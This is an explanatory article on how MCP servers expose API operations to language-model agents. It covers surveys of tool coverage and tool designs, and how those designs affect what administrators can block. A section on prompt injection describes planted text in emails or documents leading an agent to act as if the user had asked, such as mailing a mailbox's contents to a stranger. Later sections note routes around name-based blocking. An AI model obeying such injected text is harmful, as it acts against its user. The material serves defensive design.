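# Choosing which API operations to expose to language-model agents through protocol servers, and the security consequences

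## How a protocol server connects a language model to an API

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot search a mailbox or change a customer record unless other software carries out the action. A protocol server is one such program, and it offers a service's functions to AI applications in a standard form. People usually call an application an agent when it lets a model use these functions over several steps and choose each next step. Whoever builds the server decides which of the service's functions the model can reach, and this determines much of what can go wrong when the agent makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it.

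### API operations and OpenAPI specifications

Programs use a service through its application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the service accepts from other software. Each action the service offers is an API operation. On the web, an operation usually pairs an HTTP method with an address pattern. GET reads something, POST creates something or starts a process, PUT replaces something and DELETE removes it. In `GET /messages/{id}`, `{id}` stands for the identifier of a particular message. The rest of this section uses the example of a small, invented mail service with six operations.

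| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `GET /messages` | Lists messages that match a search |
| `GET /messages/{id}` | Returns one message in full |
| `POST /drafts` | Saves a new draft |
| `PUT /drafts/{id}` | Replaces the text of a draft |
| `POST /drafts/{id}/send` | Sends a draft |
| `DELETE /messages/{id}` | Deletes a message |

Many API owners also publish an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable file that lists the API's operations with their parameters, replies and login requirements. For `GET /messages`, the file would record that `from takes text`, that `limit` takes a whole number, and that the caller needs permission to read mail. Software can generate documentation or code from the file, and a server builder can start from it. But API owners write these files for programmers, who already know what they want to call, so the server builder still has to decide which operations suit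 a language model.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The most widely used standard for protocol servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024. It has since donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to Carey's *The next generation of MCP* (2026). In July 2026, the MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Claude's directory alone listed more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

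MCP divides the work among three components. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model (or calls it over the internet), keeps the conversation and deals with the user. The server offers tools and data. The client is a part of the host that exchanges messages with one server, so the host has a separate client for each server. For example, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client for the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another for a server that reads local files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The file server runs on the user's machine and communicates through the standard input and output of its process. Sentry's server runs on Sentry's platform and communicates over HTTP.

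The host has most of the authority. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives it control over which connections exist and has it enforce consent requirements and combine results from different servers. Under one of the document's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the user's privacy but limits the server's context. For example, a mail server called to save a draft receives the recipient and the text but not the conversation that led to them, so it cannot determine whether the user requested the draft or the model wrote it for some other reason.

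### Tools, resources, prompts and function calling

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sorts by who controls their use. Tools are functions that the model can choose to call, such as a mail search. Resources are data that the application attaches to the conversation, such as the user's list of mail folders. Prompts are templates that the user picks, for example a menu entry that starts a summary of the week's mail.

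The division is a convention, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows applications to present tools in any way they like. Tools still matter most for security, because a model can call one without the user selecting it and a tool can change things outside the conversation. Resources also carry risk, because a document attached as a resource can expose the model to text written by an outsider, just as a tool result can.

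In ordinary function calling, which predates MCP, a developer sends the model a list of function descriptions along with the user's request. The model replies with a function name and arguments in a structured format, and the developer's code runs the function. The same exchange takes place under MCP. The host fetches tool definitions from its servers, converts them to the format its model requires, and sends the model's function call to the right server, so the model never communicates with a server directly.

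MCP makes an integration reusable. AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* recommends it where several applications should share one integration, but notes that it adds a server to operate or trust and a compatibility boundary to test. Carey quotes the head of engineering at Linear, which makes project-management software, as saying that the company built its server once and it works with whatever AI application customers bring. This reuse has a security drawback, because the server's builder does not know which host or model will connect and so cannot count on the host to ask the user before acting.

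### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected a mailbox to a host and types "find Anna's last email and draft a reply". The mail server's builder wrote three tools, none of which sends or deletes anything. `search_messages` uses both GET operations, `create_draft` uses `POST /drafts`, and `update_draft` uses `PUT /drafts/{id}`.

The client first needs the tool list. It sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back definitions like this one:

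```json
{
  "name": "search_messages",
  "description": "Find messages in the user's mailbox, newest first, with their text.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "Name or address of the sender" },
      "limit": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20 }
    },
    "required": ["from"]
  }
}
```

The model reads the description to judge when the tool is useful. The input schema defines the arguments a call takes, and here the builder has capped a search at twenty messages. The host merges the tool lists from all its servers into one. Model Context Protocol lets a server shorten its tool list to match the caller's permissions, so a user with read-only access might get only `search_messages`.

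The host now gives the model the user's sentence and the tool definitions. The model produces a function call that names `search_messages`, with "Anna" as the sender and a limit of one. At this point nothing has touched the mailbox. The model has written a request, and the host can carry it out, refuse it or put it to the user. If the call goes ahead, the client sends the message below (which omits the header carrying the user's access token):

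```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_messages

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_messages",
    "arguments": { "from": "Anna", "limit": 1 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
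      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments and translates the call into two API requests. `GET /messages?from=Anna&limit=1` finds the newest match, and `GET /messages/{id}` retrieves its text. The mail service receives both requests with a valid token and applies the same checks it would apply to any other program. The requests need not indicate that a language model is involved.

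If two people called Anna have written to the user, the server can return a result of type `input_required` with a question attached. The client asks the user the question, then repeats the original call with the answer and a new message number. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) allows a server to ask only if the client has declared that it can handle such questions. The `elicitation` entry in the message above makes that declaration.

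Once it is clear which Anna the user means, the server returns her email as text. The host adds the text to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then writes a call to `create_draft` with a recipient and a reply. The server sends `POST /drafts` to the mail service and returns the new draft's identifier, and the model reports that the draft is ready. If the user asks for a shorter reply, the model can pass that identifier to `update_draft`. The user must send the draft themselves, in their ordinary mail program.

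Five parties can restrict what happens along this route, at different points:

| Step | Who can restrict it, and how |
|---|---|
| Connecting the mailbox | The API owner defines which permissions exist. The administrator can forbid the connection, and the user can grant fewer permissions. |
| Tool list | The server builder decides which tools exist. The administrator or host can hide some of them, or the whole server. |
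| Model's choice | The host decides which tools the model sees. Instructions and descriptions influence the choice among them but do not fix it. |
| Tool call | The host can block the call or ask the user, who can refuse. The administrator can filter calls on the way to the server. |
| API request | The server builder can reject or narrow the arguments. The API owner checks the token and can limit the number of requests. |
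| Result | The server builder can leave out fields or attachments. The host can withhold or shorten the text before the model gets it. |
| Finished draft | The user can edit it, send it or throw it away. |

Some of these restrictions hold more firmly than others. The opening page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but also that MCP cannot enforce this at the protocol level. Under the page's own rules, words such as "must" are binding only when they are in capitals, and the consent rule is in lower case. The page on tools says that users SHOULD be able to deny a call, which is only a recommendation. A host can therefore run every call without asking and still follow the standard. However, if the builder leaves an operation out of a server, no host can reach it through that server.

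### The protocol since July 2026

The messages above follow the specification of 28 July 2026, which made the protocol stateless: each request carries everything the server needs to process it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the page on the base protocol, forbids servers to rely on earlier requests for context, even those on the same connection, and requires them to reject any request that lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities. There is no opening handshake and no session. Clients may send `server/discover` to learn in advance what a server supports, and every server must implement it. The change was made mainly so that any copy of a server can answer any request, which lets a company spread traffic over many machines without a shared record of who is connected. Clients may also state their name and version, but the protocol does not verify these, and the *Overview*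 advises against basing security decisions on them.

The call message includes the tool's name in both the body and the `Mcp-Name` header. Carey explains that this lets a gateway (a program between host and server that logs, filters or blocks calls) apply its rules from the headers without parsing the body. However, a gateway could approve the tool named in the header while the server runs a different one named in the body. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires servers that process the body to reject a request when the two names differ.

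Some tasks still need memory from one call to the next. For these, the server returns a handle, such as the draft's identifier, which the model includes as an ordinary argument in later calls. Where users log in, the server should not accept a handle as proof of permission, so it has to check the caller's rights at every use. The server can also attach saved state to an `input_required` reply, and the client returns that state unchanged with the user's answer. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers are to treat the returned state as possibly altered by an attacker, because it passes through the client.

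MCP dates from 25 November 2024 (Model Context Protocol, *One Year of MCP*, 2025) and began as a way for one person's AI application to reach programs on the same machine. The March 2025 version introduced the current form of HTTP transport. Work on the June 2025 version focused on structured tool results, authorization based on OAuth, questions to the user and better security guidance (Model Context Protocol, *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release*, 2025). The November 2025 version added experimental support for long-running work. In all these versions, a client opened with a handshake, and over HTTP the server could then assign a session ID that later requests had to include. Servers sent questions for the user over a connection that had to stay open. The fifth version, from July 2026, is still current, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026)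 sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next. The project's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a redesign of the interface for tool calls and a way for clients to discover a server's tools gradually instead of loading the full list at the start.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model reads text in a piece of content and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The content can be anything that an outsider can write and an agent will read, such as an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document or a note in a customer record. An attacker may only need to send the user an email, with no password or access to the host or the server.

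The weakness comes from how a model receives its input. Each time the host runs the model, it assembles one long text from its own standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of tool calls. The Model Context Protocol's architecture guide describes results as going back to the model "as part of the conversation flow". The model processes the whole text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Markers in the sequence show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the learned weighting can fail. A language model has no separate input for data, unlike a database, which can receive a command and its data separately and will not execute the data.

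To draft a reply, the model has to work out what Anna is asking for and act on some of it. If she asks when a meeting starts, the model has to check the calendar to reply well. An agent that never acted on requests in emails would be nearly useless for email, so the model has to judge which requests the user would want it to act on, and attackers try to mislead that judgement.

The checks in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deal mostly with the form of a result. MCP requires servers to sanitise what their tools return and advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model, but the page that sets out these rules does not define what counts as sanitised. Checking a result against a schema can confirm that a message body is a string, but not what the model will do after reading it.

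The harm a successful injection does depends on which tools the model can call. If the model has only the mail server described above, a planted instruction could make it search for unrelated messages or write a misleading draft, which the user might still catch before sending. If the builder had also exposed `POST /drafts/{id}/send`, the same instruction could make the model email a stranger under the user's name, unless the host, a gateway or the API blocked the call.

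## Which API operations builders expose and which they leave out

The invented mail server leaves out two of the mail service's six operations, the one that sends a draft and the one that deletes a message. Companies with real APIs choose among hundreds of operations. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of these choices. It compares the tools on official MCP servers with the operations in the same companies' OpenAPI specifications. GitHub's API, for example, has more than 600 operations, while its MCP server had 51 tools.

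### How the study matched tools to operations

The researchers began with the 345 entries in Anthropic's catalogue of official servers on 31 July 2025. Removing entries without working source code left 279. They then kept the 165 servers whose companies publicly document a REST API, in which an HTTP method and an address identify each operation. Dropping projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars left 116 servers. For 42 of these, the company also published an OpenAPI specification, and together these specifications list 6,966 operations. The sample leans towards established products with well-documented APIs, so servers that companies build for internal use may differ.

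Two of the 116 servers build their tool lists from each user's settings, so the researchers examined the tools of the other 114. On 87 servers, every tool called the company's REST API. On 80 of those, every tool was a thin wrapper, which passes the model's arguments to the API and returns its reply with only routine work in between, such as adding login details. Only three of the 87 had tools with extra controls such as rate limits or cleaning of responses. Because the tools do so little checking, much of what limits an agent is the choice of operations.

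Matching tools to operations was difficult because many tools call the API through a software development kit that hides the address. The researchers relied mainly on names, descriptions and parameters. Three of them independently matched the tools of ten randomly chosen servers, which had 298 tools and 857 operations. Before they discussed disagreements, their matches had an average similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical.

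They then gave the same guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and tested it on those ten servers. On average, 90% of the operations it picked for a tool were correct, and it found 84% of those it should have picked. It chose exactly the right set for 78% of the tools. The researchers then used it to match tools to operations for the remaining 32 servers. Because the model missed somewhat more correct matches than it added wrong ones, the study probably understates coverage slightly. Errors of this size could distort results for kinds of operation with few examples, but they are far too small to explain the main differences the study found.

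### How much of an API the servers cover

Coverage is the share of an API's operations that at least one tool reaches:

```text
coverage = operations that at least one tool reaches / all operations in the API
```

Mastouri and colleagues found a median coverage of 19% across the 42 APIs. The mean was 32.4%, because a few servers exposed most or all of their API, including five that exposed every operation. Altogether, 968 tools reached 1,013 of the 6,966 operations, or 14.5%. This pooled figure is lower than the median because the largest APIs contribute the most operations and have the lowest coverage.

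Median coverage was 68% in the ten APIs with at most 25 operations and 6% in the eight with more than 300. It did not fall steadily with API size. Of the two groups in between, the one with smaller APIs had a median of 14% and the one with larger APIs had a median of 19%.

Much of this pattern could arise because builders write a similar number of tools whatever the size of the API. The median server in the study had 18 tools, and nine out of ten matched tools reached a single operation. Eighteen such tools would cover 72% of an API with 25 operations and 6% of one with 300, which is close to the coverage the study found at both ends of the size range. Low coverage of a large API is therefore weak evidence that the server's builder was being cautious.

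Users often cannot switch off tools they don't want in the server itself. Of the 87 servers that relied entirely on REST, 64 (73.6%) exposed all their tools and had no setting to disable some of them. The 23 servers with such a setting were larger, with a median of 35 tools compared with 16 for the others, so their builders may have added it mainly to keep long tool lists manageable. Without the setting, users must limit tools through the host, a gateway or narrower permissions. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) advises organisations that adopt a third-party server to check which operations it exposes, and not to assume that they match the API behind it.

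### Which kinds of operation builders favour

Coverage can also be worked out for one kind of operation, such as deletions. Dividing that figure by the API's overall coverage gives the lift, which measures how strongly a server favours the kind:

```text
coverage of a kind = operations of that kind that a tool reaches / all operations of that kind
omission of a kind = 1 - coverage of that kind
lift of a kind     = coverage of that kind / coverage of the whole API
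```

Suppose an API has 100 operations and a server exposes 20 of them, so that overall coverage is 20%:

| Kind | In the API | Exposed | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 50 | 15 | 30% | 30 / 20 = 1.5 |
| Writes | 40 | 4 | 10% | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |
| Deletions | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |

The server exposes reads at one and a half times the average rate for all operations (a lift of 1.5), and writes and deletions at half the average rate (a lift of 0.5). Writes and deletions have the same lift even though the agent gets four writes and only one deletion, because lift compares rates, not counts. Operations of a kind with low lift can still be exposed, and a single deletion may be enough to do serious damage.

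Mastouri and colleagues calculated each kind's lift separately for each API, then averaged it over the APIs that contained that kind. They used HTTP methods to classify operations, counting GET as reading, DELETE as destructive, and POST, PUT or PATCH (which alters part of an item) as changing. Deprecated operations are those the API's owner has marked as outdated. To sort operations by subject, the researchers grouped the tags that API owners attach to operations and named each group by hand. An operation can belong to several kinds.

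| Kind of operation | APIs containing it | Average lift | Omission, average of APIs | Omission, all operations pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 42 | 1.26 | 62% | 81% |
| Listing | 40 | 1.45 | 59% | 82% |
| Changing | 39 | 0.87 | 72% | 89% |
| Destructive | 32 | 0.63 | 80% | 93% |
| Deprecated | 13 | 0.66 | 89% | 95% |
| Analytics | 15 | 1.50 | 59% | 27% |
| Events and workflow | 17 | 2.24 | 66% | 91% |
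| Authentication | 17 | 0.27 | 94% | 95% |
| Authorization | 15 | 0.34 | 95% | 94% |
| Settings | 11 | 0.15 | 90% | 97% |
| User management | 17 | 0.40 | 89% | 96% |

Builders favour read operations, but most servers are not read-only. About half the operations in the 42 specifications change or delete something, compared with about 35% of the operations that the servers expose (293 that change something and 57 that delete something, out of 1,013). The average server omits around 95% of the operations that control who can log in and what they may do.

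Events and workflow has the highest average lift in the table, but this figure needs care because the servers expose only 9% of all workflow operations, less than the 14.5% for operations in general. Averaging ratios can produce this result. For example, if a server exposes 6 of an API's 300 operations, including one of its five workflow operations, overall coverage is 2%, workflow coverage is 20%, and the lift is 10. A single API like this adds about half a point to an average over 17 APIs. The evidence for analytics is firmer, because builders expose it more than average by both measures.

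The workflow group also includes triggers, schedules and automations. An agent that can start an automation may set off further actions that are not in its tool list, so a high lift for this group could matter more for security than a high lift for analytics.

HTTP methods are a crude guide to what an operation does. In the invented mail service, `POST /drafts` and `POST /drafts/{id}/send` would both count as changing data, although only the second contacts someone outside the organisation. Some APIs also use POST for searches, which change nothing. The study has no category for outbound operations, such as sending a message or sharing a file, so it cannot show whether builders are more reluctant to expose these than operations that only save data. That would be among the most useful things to know about prompt injection.

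### Whether builders omit operations on purpose

Mastouri and colleagues conclude that the pattern is "the result of deliberate curation". Retrieval and analytics have lifts well above 1, while authentication, authorization and settings have lifts well below 1. They argue that every kind of operation would have a lift near 1 if builders had exposed an even sample of each API. The differences are large enough to make an even sample implausible, although the study gives no confidence intervals for them and each subject category is based on only 10 to 20 APIs.

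A builder can choose operations deliberately without thinking about security. The researchers read the servers' code but did not ask the developers for their reasons, and some of their results fit poorly with the idea that builders left out whatever looked most dangerous. Settings, a mixed group that includes user preferences as well as single sign-on, has the lowest lift, at 0.15. Key management, which covers encryption and signing keys, has a lift of 0.53. The servers expose 12.5% of key-management operations, not far below the 14.5% for operations in general. The evidence is thin, with only 88 such operations in 11 APIs, but a builder who ranked operations by danger would be unlikely to expose keys more readily than preferences. It seems at least as likely that many builders considered what users would want an assistant to do, and left administrative work to the people who already do it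 through other screens.

Builders also leave out operations to make a server easier for a model to use. *Designing an MCP Server for AI Agents* (2026), by the security company SpecterOps, describes removing some tools and combining others on the server for BloodHound, the company's product for investigating security weaknesses. SpecterOps wanted the agent to understand what to do next in an investigation, and found that each simplification made the server easier to use. This is only one company's account, but it shows that a builder can cut a tool list substantially to improve usability.

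Builders may also leave out some operations because they are technically awkward. Mastouri and colleagues found a lift of 0.80 for operations with unusually long address patterns. A deletion often has a longer address than a listing because it must identify one particular item, so part of the low lift for deletions might come from address length rather than from what a deletion does. The study measured each feature separately, so its results can't be used to separate these explanations.

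Other operations may be missing because the builder had not added them yet. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions and found that the average number of tools tended to rise from one version to the next. By the latest version, developers had dropped 22.1% of the tools they started with and modified another 32.5%. Mastouri and colleagues sampled different servers, but an operation that was missing from a server in 2025 could easily have been added in a later release.

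A builder's reason for leaving out an operation makes no difference to a user deciding whether to connect a server today, but it affects whether a later version is likely to include that operation. A builder who left out deletion because it seemed too dangerous will probably keep it out, while one who ran out of time may add it in an ordinary update. An organisation that approves a server because of what it omits would need to check the tool list again when the server changes.

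### How much a single operation can reach

Coverage counts operations regardless of how much data each one exposes. The invented mail server reaches four of the service's six operations, so its coverage is 67%. If the builder removed the two tools for drafts, coverage would fall to 33%, but the agent could still read the whole mailbox. `search_messages` returns at most twenty messages at a time, but the model can call it again for another sender. If the builder instead kept the draft tools and added the operation that sends a draft, coverage would rise only from 67% to 83%, but the agent could then send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger.

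Builders' preference for read operations reduces the chance that an agent will damage records, but does little to keep those records confidential. Searches, queries and exports belong to a group that Mastouri and colleagues call data and storage, which has a lift of 1.34. In a mail or customer-record system, one search operation can matter more for confidentiality than dozens of narrow operations.

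Some tools have no API operation to count. The study's coverage figures exclude servers that do not use REST, including some that connect directly to a database. The 14 servers that used REST for only some of their tools had 110 tools that worked in other ways, about half of them through database interfaces. A tool that runs any query the model writes can read, change or delete whatever the database account allows, though it would appear as one entry in a tool list.

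An operation left out of one server may still be available from another. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 1,328,233 tools from the source code of public servers and grouped those that do the same job. They found 18 tools on different servers that send email through Gmail. Some came from organisations and others from individual developers, and their projects had last been updated between 15 and 480 days earlier. Across the whole collection, 98.5% of tools had at least one alternative. If a mail company leaves sending out of its official server, a user who wants it can probably find another server that offers it, perhaps from a developer they know nothing about.

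### Tools offered and tools used

Mastouri and colleagues studied what builders offer, while Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, estimated which tools people use and found a strong shift towards tools that act. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools from 19,388 servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the conversation, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Human validators agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

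Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. By this measure, the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The starting figure is uncertain because downloads were few in the early months and the summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* gives it as 24%, but the share clearly rose in either case. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

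These results fit with those of Mastouri and colleagues when we compare the tools on offer. Only 36% of the tools in Stein's collection are action tools, and Mastouri and colleagues found that about 35% of the API operations exposed by official servers change or delete something. The definitions differ, so the close match is partly coincidence, but both studies show that builders publish more ways to read than to act. Stein's 65% figure appears only when the tools are weighted by downloads.

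The weighting can have a large effect because Stein's method treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose there are eleven servers with ten tools each. Ten of the servers have three action tools, and the eleventh, which controls a browser, has eight. If people install each server 100 times in a month, action tools account for 35% of estimated use. If they install the browser server 4,000 times the next month and the others 100 times each, the figure rises to 70%, even though no builder has added or removed a tool. Real downloads are uneven enough for this to happen. The 13 most popular servers on NPM received 79% of the NPM downloads that Stein tracked.

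Stein also looked separately at servers published by registered companies, where the share of action tools rose even further, from 21% to 71%. So the difference between official and amateur servers does not explain the gap. The company servers include Microsoft's server for controlling a browser, which has no list of API operations behind it and so could not enter Mastouri and colleagues' comparison of 42 APIs, however many people used it.

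Browser tools also weaken the protection that a narrow server provides. A company might leave deletion out of its server, but a user's agent can still open the company's website and press the delete button. An administrator who reviews only the dedicated server would miss this route. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code with an access token. Stein also found that general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period.

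Downloads are a poor measure of real use. A developer who sets up the same server on many temporary machines may generate many downloads, while a server that runs on its owner's platform generates none. Stein's figures also exclude the ready-made connectors that users switch on inside chat applications. Office workers are likely to connect email, calendars and customer records this way, so the share of action tools in such work could be higher or lower than 65%. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so the figures for earlier months may count tools that did not exist yet.

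The results also depend on the sample. In Stein's collection, 67% of tools serve software and other IT work, while Tang and colleagues put 85% of their much larger collection outside software development. Both figures could be correct, because the surveys use different categories and Stein included only servers with at least one GitHub star or a listing in Smithery, a public registry. But since two large surveys differ this much on what the tools are for, percentages from either one can't be assumed to apply to all MCP servers.

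Download counts and tool lists don't show what an agent does once it is running. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer, with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Action tools could still make up a large share, since an agent that edits a file is acting but can usually undo the edit. The sample covers a single company's models, Claude itself classified the calls, and some of the calls may have been tests with no real effect.

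## How operations are turned into tools, and how many tools a model can handle

After choosing which operations to expose, a builder has to package them as tools. The six operations of the invented mail service could become six tools, three, or two. The packaging affects how well a model can use the server. It also affects what an administrator can block, because the simplest control is a list of permitted tool names, which a host or gateway can apply without any information about what the tools do.

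The table compares five designs for a mail server meant to let an agent send mail. The last column shows what the agent loses if an administrator blocks the tool that can send.

| Design | Possible tools | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per operation | `list_messages`, `get_message`, `create_draft`, `update_draft`, `send_draft`, `delete_message` | Sending |
| Merged operations | `read_messages`, `manage_draft`, `delete_message` | Sending and all other work on drafts |
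| Tools for a task | `find_latest_message`, `draft_reply`, `send_reply` | Sending |
| Generic tools | `fetch`, `create`, `update`, `delete`, `do_action` | Sending and every other special action |
| Search and code | `search_api`, `run_code` | All use of the mailbox |

### One tool per operation

The simplest design turns each operation into its own tool. Mastouri and colleagues found this design in 869 of the 968 tools they matched to API operations (89.8%). For example, the `get-source-languages` tool of the translation company DeepL calls only `GET /v2/languages`. Such a tool can copy its parameters from the operation, so the builder has little code to write.

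This design gives an administrator the finest control possible from allowing or blocking tools by name. Blocking `send_draft` stops the agent from sending mail but still lets it work on drafts. However, blocking by name can't distinguish between two uses of one operation, such as sending to a colleague and sending to a stranger. That requires a rule on the call's arguments, which may not contain the necessary information. In the mail service, `POST /drafts/{id}/send` takes only the draft's identifier. The recipient's address is in the draft, so a gateway would have to check the earlier call that wrote the address or look up the draft before allowing the call.

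Blocking a tool by name also fails if another tool can call the same operation. Mastouri and colleagues found 136 operations that more than one tool could call, with an average of 2.4 tools each. About two-thirds of these operations only read data, and the extra tools often gave a narrower view of it. If the mail server had a `list_unread` tool as well as `list_messages`, an administrator who blocked only `list_messages` would still let the agent list unread mail.

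### Merging related operations

The other 99 tools in the study each reach several operations. They belong to 32 of the 42 APIs, and most of them follow one of five patterns:

| Pattern | What one tool combines | Tools | APIs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection/item merge | Listing items and retrieving one of them | 33 | 18 | Shortcut: list all workflows or retrieve one |
| Multi-view read | Three or more ways to read the same kind of item | 20 | 13 | Grafana: list, search or look up an organisation's users |
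| Lifecycle action bundle | Steps that change an item's status | 16 | 9 | GitGuardian: assign, unassign, resolve, ignore or reopen an incident |
| Scope unification | The same operation for a whole account and for part of it | 12 | 8 | Mailgun: statistics for the account or for one domain |
| CRUD collapse | Creating, reading, updating or deleting a simple item | 6 | 4 | GitHub: read, change or delete a subscription to a repository's notifications |

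The patterns account for 87 of the 99 tools, because the researchers dropped any pattern that appeared in only one API.

The two most common patterns, which together cover 53 tools, only read data. In the mail server, `read_messages` could return a list when the model gives no identifier and one full message when it does. The model would then have one fewer choice to make between similar tools. But if the list contains only senders and subjects, the administrator could no longer permit the list while blocking the full text.

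Merging causes more trouble when one tool combines a harmless change with a risky one. Suppose `manage_draft` takes an `action` argument that can be `create`, `update` or `send`. An administrator who controls tools by name must permit all three actions or none. A gateway could read the `action` argument and refuse `send`, but someone has to write that rule for this tool and recheck it if the builder adds a fourth action.

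Merging operations also makes tool annotations less useful. These are labels that a server attaches to its tools, such as GitHub's hint that `search_repositories` is read-only. Each label applies to the whole tool, so a tool that both reads and deletes can't accurately be labeled read-only.

So far, this is a small problem on official servers. Only 22 of the 968 tools follow either of the two patterns that bundle changes to an item, the lifecycle action bundle and the CRUD collapse.

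### Tools built around a task

A builder can also design each tool around a task users want to do, using whichever operations the task needs. In the mail server, `draft_reply` could take a message's identifier and the text of a reply. The server would look up the message, copy its sender's address into a new draft and save the draft. The tool has no recipient argument, so a mistaken or manipulated model could not use it to address the draft to anyone but that sender. A reply to an outsider's message would still go to the outsider.

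SpecterOps argues for this approach from its experience with BloodHound. An agent often has to explore before it can choose an operation. BloodHound's API had grown over many years, and some operations existed only to speed up one screen or keep an old workflow running. These distinctions did not help an agent investigating a security finding.

Once SpecterOps had cut the server to a couple of calls, it watched the agent work and added tools where the agent had difficulty. For example, the agent had to work out how BloodHound builds its web addresses before it could show the user a result there, so SpecterOps added a tool that produces the link. The company also found that a model that can write database queries tends to use them too broadly, although most questions are narrower, such as who controls an object. It kept the query tool as a fallback, restricted it to bounded, read-only queries,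 and added separate tools for the common questions. The finished server had more code than a plain wrapper would have.

One argument for plain wrappers is that they are quick to build. Quines is an engineer at Stainless, which generates code libraries and MCP servers from API descriptions. In *API to MCP*, Quines recommends one tool per operation when an API has clear schemas and its operations are simple, uniform or independent. Releasing such a server also shows the builder which tools models use well and which they struggle with. Quines prefers composite tools when a task needs several calls in a fixed order, or when an operation has a large schema that most uses don't require.

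These recommendations are for very different APIs, which reduces the conflict between them. BloodHound's API is large and irregular, while the mail service has six simple operations. Neither source measured the difference between the designs. SpecterOps reports accurate answers on a range of test datasets for one task, but gives no scores. Most builders do not write tools that coordinate several API calls. Among the 87 servers that relied entirely on REST, Mastouri and colleagues found only four with such tools, 63 in total.

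An administrator may find a task-based name easier to judge than an API operation, but the name does not show everything the tool does. A tool called `tidy_inbox` might archive old messages or delete them, and a later version could use another operation under the same name. To rule out deletion, the administrator would need to know which operations each tool uses, or connect the server with an access token that does not permit deletion.

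### Generic tools that take a path

Microsoft's Work IQ server gives agents access to Microsoft 365, including email, calendars, chats and files, through only ten tools. Most of them perform a general action, such as fetching or creating, and the model supplies the path to act on. According to Microsoft, a call to `fetch` with `/me/messages` reads the user's email, `create_entity` with `/me/events` adds a calendar event, and `do_action` with `/me/sendMail` sends an email.

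The other verb tools are `update_entity`, `delete_entity` and `call_function`. The model can use `search_paths` to find the available paths and `get_schema` to learn what a path requires. Of the remaining two tools, `ask` passes questions to Microsoft 365 Copilot and `list_agents` lists the agents available there. Microsoft calls this principle "Fewer tools, more paths". When it adds a service, the server gets new paths and the tool list stays at ten.

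With this design, an administrator can still make some broad decisions by tool name. Blocking `delete_entity` removes that route to deletion for every kind of item, including kinds that Microsoft adds later. But a name no longer identifies a particular kind of data or a particular action, so blocking `do_action` to prevent the agent from sending mail would also block every other operation the server treats as an action. Similarly, permitting `fetch` for calendars also permits it for email and chats.

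The decision therefore moves from the tool list to rules on paths and arguments. For the invented mail server, an administrator might use these:

```text
permit   fetch       /messages
permit   fetch       /messages/{id}
permit   create      /drafts
permit   update      /drafts/{id}
refuse   everything else
```

These rules give the agent the same operations as the server in the first section, which could not send or delete anything. The last line matters because new paths can appear without any change to the tool list. If the administrator had listed only the paths to refuse, the agent could use a new path as soon as the service offered it.

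Microsoft does have such a layer, which uses four broad permissions to control general capabilities and enforces finer limits by path, method and the customer organisation's policy. A gateway that checks only tool names would miss most of these distinctions. `ask` needs separate attention because it takes a question in ordinary language rather than a path. Even with `fetch` blocked, an agent might learn what some messages contain by asking Copilot about them.

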